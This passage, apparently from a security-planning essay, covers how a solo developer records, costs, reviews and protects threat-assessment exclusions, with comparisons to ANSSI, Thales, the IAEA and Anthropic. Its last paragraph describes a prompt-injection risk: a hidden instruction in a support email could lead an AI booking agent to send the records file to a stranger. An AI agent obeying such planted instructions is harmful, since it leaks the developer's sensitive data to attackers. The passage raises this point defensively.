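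Anthropic uses a rule of this kind for its models' dangerous abilities. If tests can't show that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold, Anthropic acts as though the model has crossed it. An assessor could treat threat sources the same way and keep every pair unless the evidence supports leaving it out. This would make the assessment longer, but mainly for the sources the developer knows least about.

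### What the records cost a small team

Suppose each record takes ten minutes and the developer's time costs $100 an hour. The case study's selection removed 63 source-scenario pairs, so recording them all would take ten and a half hours and cost $1,050. That is about the cost of fully analysing two pairs, at the $500 per pair assumed earlier.

Most of those records would repeat each other. For example, the developer has no employees, which rules out most insiders in all nine scenarios. Writing one record for each of the seven sources takes 70 minutes and costs about $117. The developer should then check whether any scenario is an exception, such as the theft of customer records by a foreign state.

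For comparison, ANSSI allows between two hours and a day for a meeting of managers, business staff and a security chief to identify and choose the pairs, not counting preparation and writing up. A solo developer can decide without persuading anyone, but may miss a bad reason that a colleague would catch. Asking a friend in the field to read seven short records would take little of their time and would probably help more than a longer form.

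Keeping the records up to date is harder than writing them. Thales's templates have a space for the length of each review cycle, but according to *Obérisk*, teams seldom fill it in because the lengths are hard to estimate. Developers could easily neglect the review dates in their own files too. It helps to attach the records to a task the developer already does. If the "no path" exclusions are on the checklist for installing a plugin, the developer will see them when the new plugin may invalidate one.

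A short list of protections that work against any attacker would also reduce the harm from mistakes in the assessment. A time limit on queries and a read-only database account protect the platform whether or not the assessor thought of the right source. For lower-risk sites, the IAEA lets governments prescribe a fixed set of measures instead of having each operator design defences against a described adversary. The developer would still need the records, but would depend on them less.

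The developer also has to keep the records away from attackers. Governments typically protect their nuclear threat assessments as sensitive information, and Anthropic withholds details of the misuse it is most worried about to avoid encouraging attempts. The developer should keep the records on another device rather than in the workspace with the source code, because the booking agent can read everything in the workspace, and a hidden instruction in a support email could make it send the file to a stranger.
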